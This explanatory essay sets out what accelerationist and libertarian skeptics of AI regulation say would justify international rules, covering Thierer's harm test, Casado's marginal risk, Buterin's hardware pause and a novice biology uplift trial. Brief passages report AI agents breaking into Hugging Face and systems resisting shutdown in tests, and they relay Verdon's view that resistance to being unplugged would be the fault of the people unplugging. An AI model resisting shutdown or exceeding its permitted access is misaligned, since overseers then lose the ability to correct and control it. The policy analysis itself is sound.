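# What accelerationists and libertarian skeptics of regulation say would justify international AI rules

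## Who the skeptics are and what counts as a stated condition

International rules on artificial intelligence are commitments between states about how companies and governments build, test and use AI systems. They range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a world body that can forbid a project. Their firmest opponents include accelerationists (who want AI progress to go faster), technology investors, and libertarian policy writers. These opponents share a distrust of regulators but little else. Some have named an event, a finding or a reform that would lead them to accept a rule they now oppose. Others refuse on principle, or imply a condition without stating it.

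### The camps

A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a tweet in May 2022, and Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name mocks effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that aims to "do the most good." E/acc's followers count both effective altruism and the field of AI safety among their adversaries. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and a second pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, argue that competition finds the uses of a new technology better than top-down control does. Both founders have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, but they object to fear as the main guide to policy.

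E/acc attracted technology figures such as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He is better known for techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and that slowing it costs lives. The two camps overlap, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists both e/acc founders among its "patron saints". His colleague Martin Casado leads the firm's infrastructure practice and invests in advanced AI systems, as a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* notes. Casado instead draws on the history of computer security and asks for research on what AI adds to existing dangers. Both men have money invested in the industry that the rules would bind.

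Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his variant of accelerationism d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, also wants to speed up technology, but first the kinds that spread power and help people defend themselves, such as open-source vaccines, better cybersecurity and tools for judging information. He objects to e/acc because, where attack is easier than defence, plain acceleration leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody gaining permanent power by posing as the protector. He is just as wary of central control for the sake of safety, because the danger often comes from the centre.

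These allies can be far apart, as they were on California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take safety-testing measures before release, and would have made them liable if they took too little care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, described the veto as a relief to advocates of common-sense regulation. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open source, since its cost threshold spared all but the largest models. He objected instead that the drafters had fitted the bill too closely to the technology of the day. By January 2025 he could cite DeepSeek v3, a top-quality model that cost about $6 million to train.

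The policy writers come from think tanks, universities and magazines. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute who earlier worked at the Mercatus Center and the Cato Institute, has written the most about the general theory. Jennifer Huddleston at Cato works on the same questions, and the magazine Reason has brought Thierer's case to a wider libertarian readership. The economist Tyler Cowen helped found "progress studies", a movement that looks at what drives and what obstructs technological and economic advance. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he explains that people use the politer label "classical liberal" to signal that they have libertarian impulses but accept that the state has to provide defence, infrastructure and a stable setting for business. The difference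 matters for AI because someone who thinks defence is the state's job can count protection against catastrophic risk as part of it. Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but makes an exception for catastrophic risk.

### Who has to prove what

Two opposed defaults underlie most of these quarrels. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) favours the default named in the title: people may experiment with new technologies and business models without prior approval, and society deals with problems as they appear, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which Thierer defines as authorities restricting or forbidding an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm.

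One of his examples is a home genetic test. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 kit, and it later let the company back on the market with only limited results for customers. Suppose nobody yet knows whether buyers misread such results and make bad medical decisions. Under the precautionary principle, the kit stays off the market and the company has to produce the studies to find out, whereas permissionless innovation lets the company keep selling it unless the agency can show serious harm. The burden of proof determines who loses out while the facts are missing, and with AI they may be missing for a long time.

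Some defenders of precaution would not recognise Thierer's version of it. Todt and Lujan (2014) describe the basic idea of precaution as a duty to regulate a technology whenever there are reasonable indications of possible important damage to health or the environment, such as irreversible damage. On that reading, a regulator must produce some evidence before the developer has to respond. Thierer says his own view is "not an absolutist position" and that precaution may be right where a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* likewise presents his framework as leaving room for testing, certification and some regulation. Moderates on the two sides therefore disagree about how much evidence is enough and who has to gather it.

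They also disagree about what the evidence must show. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) concedes that both sides lack a widely shared definition of "technological harm". A skeptic's promise to accept rules once somebody demonstrates harm is therefore definite only if he also says which harms count.

### A ladder of international rules

"International regulation" covers such different commitments that we learn little from whether someone supports or opposes the whole idea. The commitments can be roughly ranked by how much freedom of action a government gives up.

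| Type of rule | What governments would agree to do | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other quickly when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | Some secrecy |
| Soft law | Follow norms and informal agreements that have no legal force | Some reputation, if they ignore them |
| Shared testing standards | Test powerful systems by common methods | Part of the say over how their own developers test |
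| Limits on specific uses | Ban or restrict named applications, such as certain weapons | Those applications |
| Verified limits on training | Cap or pause the training of the largest systems and let others check | Control over their largest computing facilities, and privacy about them |
| Global regulator | Give a standing world body power to license or forbid AI development | The final word |

Thierer opposes the strongest forms of international AI rules but consistently accepts many of the weaker ones. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he calls for continuous communication among countries and developers and sees an important role for soft law. He also grants that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. But he rejects a global regulatory authority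 as "both unwise and unlikely to work" and thinks pauses are futile because many nations would never forgo capabilities that their adversaries are developing.

If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. In the more advanced version of his proposal, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any of the three could halt all the hardware by withholding its signature, but none could favour particular users, because a signature that authorised one machine would authorise them all. Buterin fears central authority, but he can accept this severe, verified limit on computing because the signatories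 would have only the power to stop everything, with no discretion over who gets to build what. The same reasoning would rule out a global regulator that could choose who receives a licence.

### What counts as a stated condition

A stated condition is an event, finding or institutional change that a named person has said would lead them to accept a rule they now oppose. General admissions that government has some role do not qualify, because they don't identify any such event, finding or change. Thierer's remark that "a dose of precautionary policy" may at times be necessary does not qualify either, for the same reason. Thierer and Wilt's ten-point checklist, *Permissionless Innovation* (not the book of the same title), comes much closer to stating a condition, because it reserves targeted laws for cases with a potential for "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible harm".

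A flat refusal does not count as a stated condition either. Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and names no discovery that would change his mind. Ball, by contrast, already supports rules against catastrophic misuse. He points to AI systems that might allow devastating cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, which suggests he thinks any condition he once had has now been met.

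Of the remaining conditions, those a skeptic stated deserve more weight than those a reader has to infer, because an inferred condition is a guess about what someone thinks. Casado stated one when he wrote that policymakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI, meaning the extra danger that AI systems add beyond what people could already do without them. Verdon and Bayeslord state no condition. They claim that regulators cannot see enough of a complex economy to steer it, but it would be a mistake to infer that better information could win them over, because they add that such control would fail even if the controllers could observe everything.

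A condition may also be necessary or sufficient, and public debate often confuses the two. Casado's "only" makes his condition necessary. He will not support new kinds of regulation without an understanding of marginal risk, but he has not promised to support any once he has it. Buterin's condition is sufficient. If he "was convinced" that the world needed something stronger than liability, he writes, the hardware pause "is what I would go for". This condition is vague because he does not say what would convince him to build the mechanism. He is more definite about when to use it, which is when there are warning signs that near-superintelligent AI has begun to do things that risk catastrophic damage.

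Finally, some conditions concern evidence of danger and others concern the quality of institutions. Casado's is plainly about danger. Cowen's is about institutions. In a sentence that Ball quotes, he wants methods of oversight that are useful for safety and give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". No study of what AI can do would meet that condition. New evidence of danger could even make it harder to meet, since Ball expects national-security officials who grasp the power of frontier AI to try to keep it for themselves. Thierer, in *Articles by Adam Thierer*, has a similar worry about proposals to control the most advanced systems. He thinks they would replace a hypothetical risk from AI with a "very real" one from authoritarian control over computation and science, so more proof of danger would not address his objection either.

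### From domestic law to an international rule

Many of these conditions concern domestic law. Casado asks what position "the United States can take", and Thierer and Wilt advise lawmakers on statutes. If researchers determined the marginal risks of AI, Casado's argument would at most support a new American law, and a commitment between countries would need a further reason.

One reason to make a rule international is that the harm crosses borders. If a developer in one country releases a model that lets an attacker shut down hospitals in another, the victims' government may have little power over the developer, however good its own laws are. Another reason is that countries undercut each other. Innovators move to countries with friendlier regulation, which Thierer calls "global innovation arbitrage." He tends to use this as an argument against strict rules at home, and in a letter to the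 New York Times he argued that a new American licensing authority would stall the country's AI industry and let China and others get ahead. For someone who already accepts a domestic rule, though, the same mobility is a reason to want other countries to adopt it too.

The undercutting argument depends on the argument about borders more than it first appears to. If the harm stays local, a country that drives its developers abroad loses business but stays safe, so its complaint is economic. If the developers can still harm the country from abroad, their departure defeats the purpose of the law. Even then, the argument does not settle how strong international measures should be. Cross-border harm might justify only an incident channel if each country can protect itself once warned.

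Some measures with effects abroad involve no commitment between states. Casado credits American export restrictions on computer chips with "limited but likely positive outcomes", and a government can impose those alone. A skeptic may therefore favour action against a foreign danger without wanting a treaty. Buterin's condition directly concerns international rules, because his mechanism depends on international bodies. He also prefers limits that put everyone "on an equal footing" to a race in which one country wins and dictates terms to the rest.

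## What accelerationist manifestos and their authors say about limits

Verdon and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022, and Andreessen followed with his manifesto in October 2023. Neither text names a condition for accepting rules. Verdon has come closer to naming one in interviews, and his answers have softened.

### From the manifestos to the interviews

The e/acc founders say little about regulation in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* beyond warning that "over-regulating" technology suppresses variance, by which they mean the variety of firms, products and ideas that competition selects from. The word "over-regulating" suggests that less regulation would be acceptable, but they never say how much or what would justify it.

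Andreessen's manifesto is longer and angrier. It has 5,200 words and about 108 statements, according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He opens with "We are being lied to" and treats Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator as a myth that haunts people's nightmares, as Hagy (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*. Frankenstein and the Terminator are fictional, but Oppenheimer was a real person whose bomb worked. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the essay on 1 January 2026, when it reposted the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

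In December 2023, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asked Verdon about four proposals from a group that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The group wanted access to AI labs for independent auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory safety measures once a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the one-third figure arbitrary. He expected auditing firms to appear without a law, since customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He gave no answer on mandatory safety measures and talked instead about a government-backed AI cartel, which worried him more.

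The physicist Hsu interviewed Verdon at a conference in Berkeley, apparently in June 2026, because they discuss Anthropic's Claude Fable model as that week's news. Verdon said he had once wanted no centralization but now thought some balance was important. He argued that so little information reaches the top of a government that only very simple controls should come back down. He cited the US Federal Reserve as a model, saying it makes a single choice. He said "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but he thought every current proposal had the wrong scope. He said no regulation is best "until we figure out" how the technology really works.

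He states only part of a condition. People would have to understand how AI works, but he gives no test for when they understand enough, and because he says only "maybe", he commits to nothing even then. He also treats ignorance as a reason to leave AI alone, while a defender of precaution would see it as a reason for care.

Verdon did not apply this condition to international rules either. When one of the interviewers asked about a pause agreed between the United States and China, he said that both countries would secretly carry on because there is "too much upside". He did not mention understanding the technology, and better science would not resolve his objection.

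### Growth as the overriding good

These answers rest on four premises, namely that growth or intelligence matters above everything else, that delay causes deaths, that markets and competition correct errors, and that the real danger is central control. An incident can refute a premise only if it is a factual claim rather than a judgment about what matters.

Verdon bases his view of growth on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy, and that life emerged from this tendency. Verdon concludes that people ought to help the process along, and he measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. Experiments could count against England's theory, but they can't test Verdon's conclusion, because a tendency in nature doesn't determine what people should want. A reader commenting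 on the founding text made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger organisms.

Andreessen's version is easier to test. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", a phrase the artist Grosser kept in *Techno Optimist Manifesto Andreessen redacted by Grosser*, which deletes most of the essay. If growth matters because of the good things that follow from it, then growth that destroyed them would be bad by Andreessen's own standard. A disaster caused by AI could show him that. It might not persuade Verdon, who told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics and that energy capture is a better measure of progress. Verdon does want to avoid "unnecessary suffering" along the way, but a disaster that killed many people and left civilization growing would not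 contradict his main premise.

### What a year of delay has to buy

The claim that slowing AI costs lives is a factual one, and we can put numbers into it. Verdon told Hsu that nobody can even estimate the reward we would give up, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that a one-year delay costs one million lives, and that the catastrophe it might prevent would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

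reduction in the probability of catastrophe × 8 billion > 1 million.

The delay therefore has to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. But a year of safety work would not remove the whole danger. If it removed a tenth, the probability of catastrophe without the delay would have to exceed 0.125 percent, or 1 in 800, for the delay to be worthwhile.

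| Lives a one-year delay costs | Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in probability needed | Starting probability needed, if a year removes a tenth of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 points | 0.125% |
| 10 million | 8 billion | 0.125 points | 1.25% |
| 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 points | 7.5% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 10 points | 100% |

Roughly sixty million people die each year from all causes, so that row describes an AI that eventually abolishes death. The eventual level is the right one to use because, even if the benefits build up slowly to a million lives a year, a one-year delay pushes the whole schedule back, and the shortfalls in all the later years add up to one million. The last row shows how much depends on the size of the catastrophe. Someone could accept a delay to prevent extinction but reject the same delay to prevent an attack that kills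 ten million people.

Andreessen also counts people who do not exist yet. He believes the population could grow to 50 billion or more (Jones, 2023). Counting these people makes extinction a greater loss, but it also makes delay a greater loss, because delay postpones their lives. Suppose a civilization of that size would last 10,000 years. A one-year delay loses at most one of those years and extinction loses all of them, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 10,000, whatever the population.

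The sums rest on the assumptions that every life counts equally, that somebody uses the year to reduce the danger, and that the delay does no other harm. They may also overstate the harm from a narrow limit. Verdon's example of a machine doing what no human mind could is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A government could cap the largest general-purpose systems and leave such tools alone. If most of the medical benefit came from those tools, the cap would cause far fewer deaths than a halt to all AI.

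Verdon could object that the risk can't be estimated. He told Fridman that he has no estimate of the probability of doom, because small uncertainties in a complex system grow exponentially until prediction fails. But to reject the delay in the first row, he would have to know that it reduces the risk by less than 1 in 8,000, and he argues that nobody can know such things. He falls back on the claim that physics favours growth. Even if it does, that general tendency is little evidence of whether one species will survive a particular century.

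His better objection is that the thresholds are so low that almost any frightening story would meet them, and people could use the method to delay every new technology. He therefore asks worried people to trace the chain of events leading to doom and give a probability for each step. He also complains that safety is never finished, since people can always ask for another nine after 99.9999 percent. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is similar to the request for probabilities.

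Suppose each year of delay added another nine to the level of safety, starting from 99 percent. The first year would remove 0.9 percentage points of risk, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The third reduction is less than the 0.0125 points needed to justify a year of delay, so anyone who accepted the numbers in the first row would agree to two years and refuse a third.

The sum leaves out the harm a pause might do. If enforcing a pause made a lasting tyranny more likely, that harm would belong on the other side of the inequality, and Verdon thinks it is very large. His case against delay then depends less on the lives lost in waiting than on his beliefs about governments.

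### Markets that correct errors, and the fear of central control

Verdon expects the market to make AI safe. He argues that customers who are liable for what a product does will not buy unreliable AI, so reliable AI will spread, and he compares this process to the domestication of wolves into dogs. When Fridman objected that buyers lack information and that some people act in bad faith, Verdon proposed free speech as the remedy.

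Experience could refute this claim. Buyers notice failures that hurt them, but they can keep buying a system whose failures hurt other people. Errors might also arrive faster than competitors can fix them. Verdon himself described a similar limit when he explained quantum computers. He said engineers can correct errors by adding components, but only if each component is good enough. Otherwise, every addition adds more errors than it removes.

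He did not apply this to markets. If he did, he could measure whether serious failures become rarer or more common as AI spreads. He could infer little about extinction from that, because market participants learn from failures they survive.

His case against central control also begins with the fact that people with too much power have done horrible things, which he thinks is better evidence than fears drawn from films. He told Hsu that badly run governments persist after a badly run company would have failed. He adds that central control gives somebody a single point to corrupt, and he cites the few board members who nearly brought down OpenAI in 2023.

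A fair test would look for agencies that have held strong powers over a dangerous technology without becoming tyrannical. Aviation regulators, for example, have been able to ground aircraft for decades without taking over their countries. Verdon could answer that control over AI might give someone power over what people believe, which control over aeroplanes does not. This is a serious reply, and it suggests that the powers a rule confers matter more than whether the rule comes from a government.

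Verdon stops arguing from evidence, though, when he discusses the worst case. When Hsu asked for a nightmare, he described a world government with one dominant AI that manufactures the public's consent, and said he would rather die than let it happen. (Peter Thiel has a related fear of world government.) Verdon's answer is close to a refusal in principle, which would stand even if every factual claim behind it turned out to be false. A refusal with an unstated condition, by contrast, depends on a fact, but the person has not said what observation would undermine it.

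Andreessen and Verdon each imply a condition that they don't state. Insofar as Andreessen opposes slowing down because it would lead to deaths, his argument would be undermined if slowing down prevented more deaths than it caused. Verdon rejects a pause between the United States and China because he predicts that both would cheat, so his objection would weaken if both could be expected to comply.

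### Whether a rule could spread power out

Verdon's fear of concentrated control suggests another condition, though he has not stated it. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capability, because a company or country that is far ahead could model the others and dominate them. His remedy is a set of rights. He would extend the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech to what machines write, and add a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, modeled on the American right to bear arms, so that no government could keep the hardware to itself. He had already discussed an "AI Bill of Rights" with Adams and Hoffman (2024) in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, and the question in the full title of Reason's December 2024 interview, *Guillaume Verdon*, comes from the Second Amendment idea. He told Hsu that not everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement,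 but that the capability gap should be smaller than it is.

A constitutional right restrains only the government that grants it, so it would not help if another country pulled ahead, or if a company did so without help from any state. Verdon already worries about how few companies supply hardware. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and ASML builds the lithography machines. If free competition kept widening the gap between the leaders and everyone else, his worry would be a reason to intervene. He has not drawn that conclusion, and instead advises people to contribute to open-source AI and join smaller laboratories.

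Several international rules could, in principle, address this fear. An incident channel gives nobody control over anyone's hardware, and none of his objections applies to it. Governments could also agree by treaty not to ban open-source models or private ownership of AI chips. Such a treaty would restrain governments, and would be the closest international equivalent of his Second Amendment.

A shared cap on the largest training runs is the more surprising candidate. Only the leaders would hit the cap, so the rest could catch up. It would also be a single number set from the top, which is the kind of control he said he could accept. He would object that inspectors would have to watch every large computing facility, and that a country that cheated would gain the lead he fears. The second objection is strong, because a cap that only honest countries obey would make the concentration worse.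 Buterin's scheme of three weekly signatures partly answers the first, since a corrupt signatory could stop the machines but not take them over. A right to computing power would still forbid anyone to hold the power to stop them.

Spreading AI widely, which is Verdon's remedy for concentrated power, also gives more people the means to attack others. He expects better AI to strengthen defences at the same pace. If attackers kept winning, everyone would be in danger, and he would have to decide whether he feared that more than concentrated power.

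### Whether the position is closed to evidence

Critics doubt that any of this would change an accelerationist's mind. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* criticizes an "absolutist framing" meant to shut out disagreement and fact-checking. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. Verdon has a stake in the outcome because his company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to develop hardware for AI. That doesn't make him wrong, so the case that accelerationists won't change their minds has to rest on how he and Andreessen handle evidence.

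Andreessen called innovation in a market system "inherently philanthropic", as Mother Jones reported. If innovation is inherently philanthropic, no harmful product could count as evidence against his claim. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments to Andreessen's manifesto, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

The problem with Verdon's position is what he calls hyperstition, the idea that believing in an outcome makes it more likely. He told Hsu that people obsessed with AI doom help bring it about. He also claimed that a company that trained its model for offensive hacking, plainly meaning Anthropic, had brought its recent troubles with the US government on itself. By this reasoning, a dangerous model or even a disaster would count as evidence against the people who worried about it. He argued similarly about machines that resist being switched off. He said current systems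 have little interest in their own survival and granted that this might change, but if it did, he would blame the conflict on the people who wanted to unplug them.

The best reply is that the founding texts were written to win support. Verdon says that worry about AI had become the only respectable view in the Bay Area and that social media rewarded extremes, so he deliberately took the opposite extreme. He told Fridman that the best arrangement lies somewhere between centralization and decentralization. His view of central authority has also changed. Critics can try to meet his request for a chain of events with a probability at each step. The people he calls doomers have a problem of their own, since every year without a disaster is compatible with a disaster later.

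This reply works better for Verdon than for Andreessen, who has not made comparable concessions. Verdon told Fridman that if nobody were working on AI safety, he would probably argue for it himself. That is a condition of sorts, but an odd one, because it depends on how many people are worried about AI rather than on how dangerous AI is. If an incident frightened the public into demanding rules, he could have more reason to oppose them.

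## Demonstrated harm as the condition for rules

Verdon wants people to understand AI before they regulate it. Other skeptics ask, more practically, for evidence that AI does serious harm, but they disagree about what the evidence has to show. Thierer lists the properties a harm must have, and Casado asks for research on marginal risk. The investors at a16z and several free-market think tanks want governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone.

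### Thierer's five words

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer writes that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally makes no sense for harms that are improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial. For threats that meet the first description, he would apply "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle, as in the legal limits on owning uranium and bazookas.

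He sometimes shortens the list. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), he leaves out high probability and adds that the vast majority of cases still fail the test. In his 2023 study for the R Street Institute, he calls the risks of lethal autonomous weapons "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" and grants that they may require some precautionary regulation, without claiming that the harm is immediate or highly probable.

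In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), Thierer applies the five-part list to outright bans. He finds permits easier to justify, such as those US regulators require for aircraft and medicines, because a permit delays a product without ruling it out. A licence to train a large AI system is a permit, so by his own reasoning it should need less proof than a ban. His list doesn't show which of the five properties aren't needed to justify a permit.

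Each word of the test excludes something that people worry about. "Highly probable" excludes a small chance of an enormous loss. A 1 percent chance of an event that kills a billion people fails this part of the test, while a near-certain accident that kills a thousand people passes. Yet Thierer also tells policymakers to settle such cases by benefit-cost analysis, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. By that method, the 1 percent chance amounts to ten million expected deaths, ten thousand times as many as the accident.

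"Immediate" excludes dangers that build up over time. An event with a 2 percent chance of happening each year has a 64 percent chance of happening within fifty years, which makes it probable but not immediate. The word also excludes dangers whose cause becomes permanent long before anyone suffers. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, even if the first attack comes five years later.

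Thierer uses "tangible" to mean physical, as opposed to psychic, so distress and manipulation fall outside the test. It is unclear whether the test covers stolen money or stolen data, which are neither physical nor psychic. European law has a similar gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the duty to report serious harm to property seems to cover only physical objects. The duty may therefore not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

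"Irreversible" excludes losses that somebody can repay, and "catastrophic" excludes small harms, however many people suffer them. For example, a million frauds of a thousand dollars each would not count as catastrophic, even though together they cost a billion dollars.

Thierer applied his general view to particular proposals in 2025 and 2026. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly. The first recommendation in the R Street Institute's summary is that federal law should override state rules on the leading AI companies and their models. A year later, in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development indefinitely and create a federal department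 to control it. They predicted that the bill would severely damage growth, national security and free speech. An indefinite pause is close to an outright ban, for which Thierer demands all five properties.

### Casado's narrow definition of marginal risk

Marginal risk ordinarily means the extra danger that AI adds. Casado's 2024 article defines it more narrowly, as "a new class of risk" that a new technology introduces and that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". His examples come from the early internet. Worms were a new kind of threat, and countries that relied heavily on computers were more vulnerable than countries that did not, so they had to rethink defence.

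If AI made bank fraud ten times as common, its marginal risk would be very large in the ordinary sense, but it might be zero in Casado's sense if banks and police could cope by doing more of what they already do. The narrow definition has some merit, because an old problem that grows may need a bigger budget rather than a new kind of law.

But if a risk counts as marginal only when it requires new policy, it is trivially true that new policy should wait for marginal risk. People would still have to argue about which risks require new policy, and Casado gives no measure for deciding that. A threshold would help, such as a doubling in successful attacks on hospitals despite normal defences.

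Casado has kept to this position. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed how people had wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk. In January 2026, on a16z's podcast, Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026) argued that lawmakers should target harmful uses until they understand AI's marginal risks better. In its notes to the episode, a16z added that where existing law falls short for some use of AI, it would accept new laws that define the marginal risk clearly and target the harm directly.

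### Regulating use and leaving development alone

The case for regulating use starts from the fact that fraud, hacking and discrimination are already illegal, whatever tool the offender uses. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues more generally that regulation should be technology neutral, so neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues in a16z's *Steven Sinofsky* that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it and that existing laws may already cover many of its risks.

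Defining what to regulate is also difficult. A speaker on the January 2026 a16z podcast argued that rules on development create "tremendous loopholes" because lawmakers have to describe the system under development, and every definition of AI so far has gone out of date. A use is much easier to describe. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World’s Next Tech Revolution* adds that thresholds based on a model's size or computing power favour large companies over newcomers who might find more efficient methods.

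Some libertarians also dislike many rules on how people use AI. Nicastro (2026) observes that Republican bills in Congress tend to regulate how companies develop and deploy language models, while Democratic bills tend to target what individuals do with them. He faults both parties for overlooking AI's benefits. His article in Reason quotes a warning that penalties of up to $25,000 would hurt hobbyists and small developers most. It also quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who credits AlphaFold to researchers' freedom to release imperfect models and improve them publicly.

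Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato, November 2026) calls for light-touch rules that address "core concerns" without sacrificing innovation. His *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, from that August, objects to a pause.

A law on use works by deterrence, so it depends on the police being able to find offenders and on offenders fearing punishment. It works badly against someone in a country that won't extradite him, or someone who expects to die in his own attack. A law that covers only use also doesn't apply if a system causes damage while its developer is still training or testing it, because nobody has put it to a harmful use.

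### Four cases

The definitions come apart when we apply them to particular harms. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the skeptics' wording.

| Case | Thierer's five properties | Casado's marginal risk | Laws on harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake fraud | Fails, since banks can repay the money and the loss is small | Fails, unless fraud overwhelms the usual defences | Fraud law already applies |
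| An AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital | Tangible and irreversible if patients die, but catastrophic only on a large scale | Open to argument, since hackers attacked hospitals before AI | Hacking law applies, if police can reach the attacker |
| A model that raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen | Potentially catastrophic and irreversible, but of unknown probability | Researchers can measure the increase | The law applies only once somebody misuses the model |
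| Loss of control with no victim yet | Fails on "tangible" and "immediate" | A new class of risk, but largely hypothetical in Casado's view | No harmful user to punish |

Deepfakes are the skeptics' easiest case. A criminal who clones an executive's voice to obtain a bank transfer has committed ordinary fraud, and a court can convict him without knowing how the model works. Lawmakers may want tougher penalties or better bank procedures, but they do not need to control research.

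A single hospital attack could kill patients without being a catastrophe in Thierer's sense. If a model let unskilled people attack hundreds of hospitals at once, the harm could become catastrophic. It would arguably also be a new class of risk, since the old policy assumed that such attacks took skill. Drawing on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an analysis from the Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, reports that an attacker with little skill could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks. It also reports that banks and hospitals are unprepared.

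Loss of control is the hardest case for all of them, because a system that resists its operators in a test has hurt nobody, and the danger lies in what a later, more capable system might do. Casado could agree that this would be a new class of risk and still oppose regulating it, because he regards the discussion so far as research questions and hypotheticals. Thierer restricts outright bans to demonstrably real risks and calls it imprudent to ban all new AI because of a possible "Terminator scenario".

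### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In the pathogen case, AI's effect on novices can be measured directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

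The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three parts (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

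Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

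This trial is close to the research Casado asked for, because the comparison group had the internet and the trial measured only what AI added. The results support the skeptics. In the laboratory, AI models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Many people had inferred that the models would make beginners dangerous because the models had scored better than experts on written biology tests. The pooled estimate also makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

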